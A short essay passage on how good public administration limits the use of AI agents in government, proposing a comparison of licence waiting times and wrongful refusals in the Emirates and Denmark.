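Good administration is probably the hardest of these advantages to acquire quickly. An autocrat can order a ministry to install AI agents, but the order won't make unreliable records accurate. Democracies face the same limit, and Albania may run into it if it connects its AI minister to its public registers.

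A fair comparison would pair states with similar resources, such as the Emirates and Denmark, and follow the same service in both. It would record how many days a business waits for a licence before and after AI agents are introduced, and how many applications the agents wrongly refuse. The Emirates might well do better on waiting time, but outsiders would have more trouble checking its refusals.
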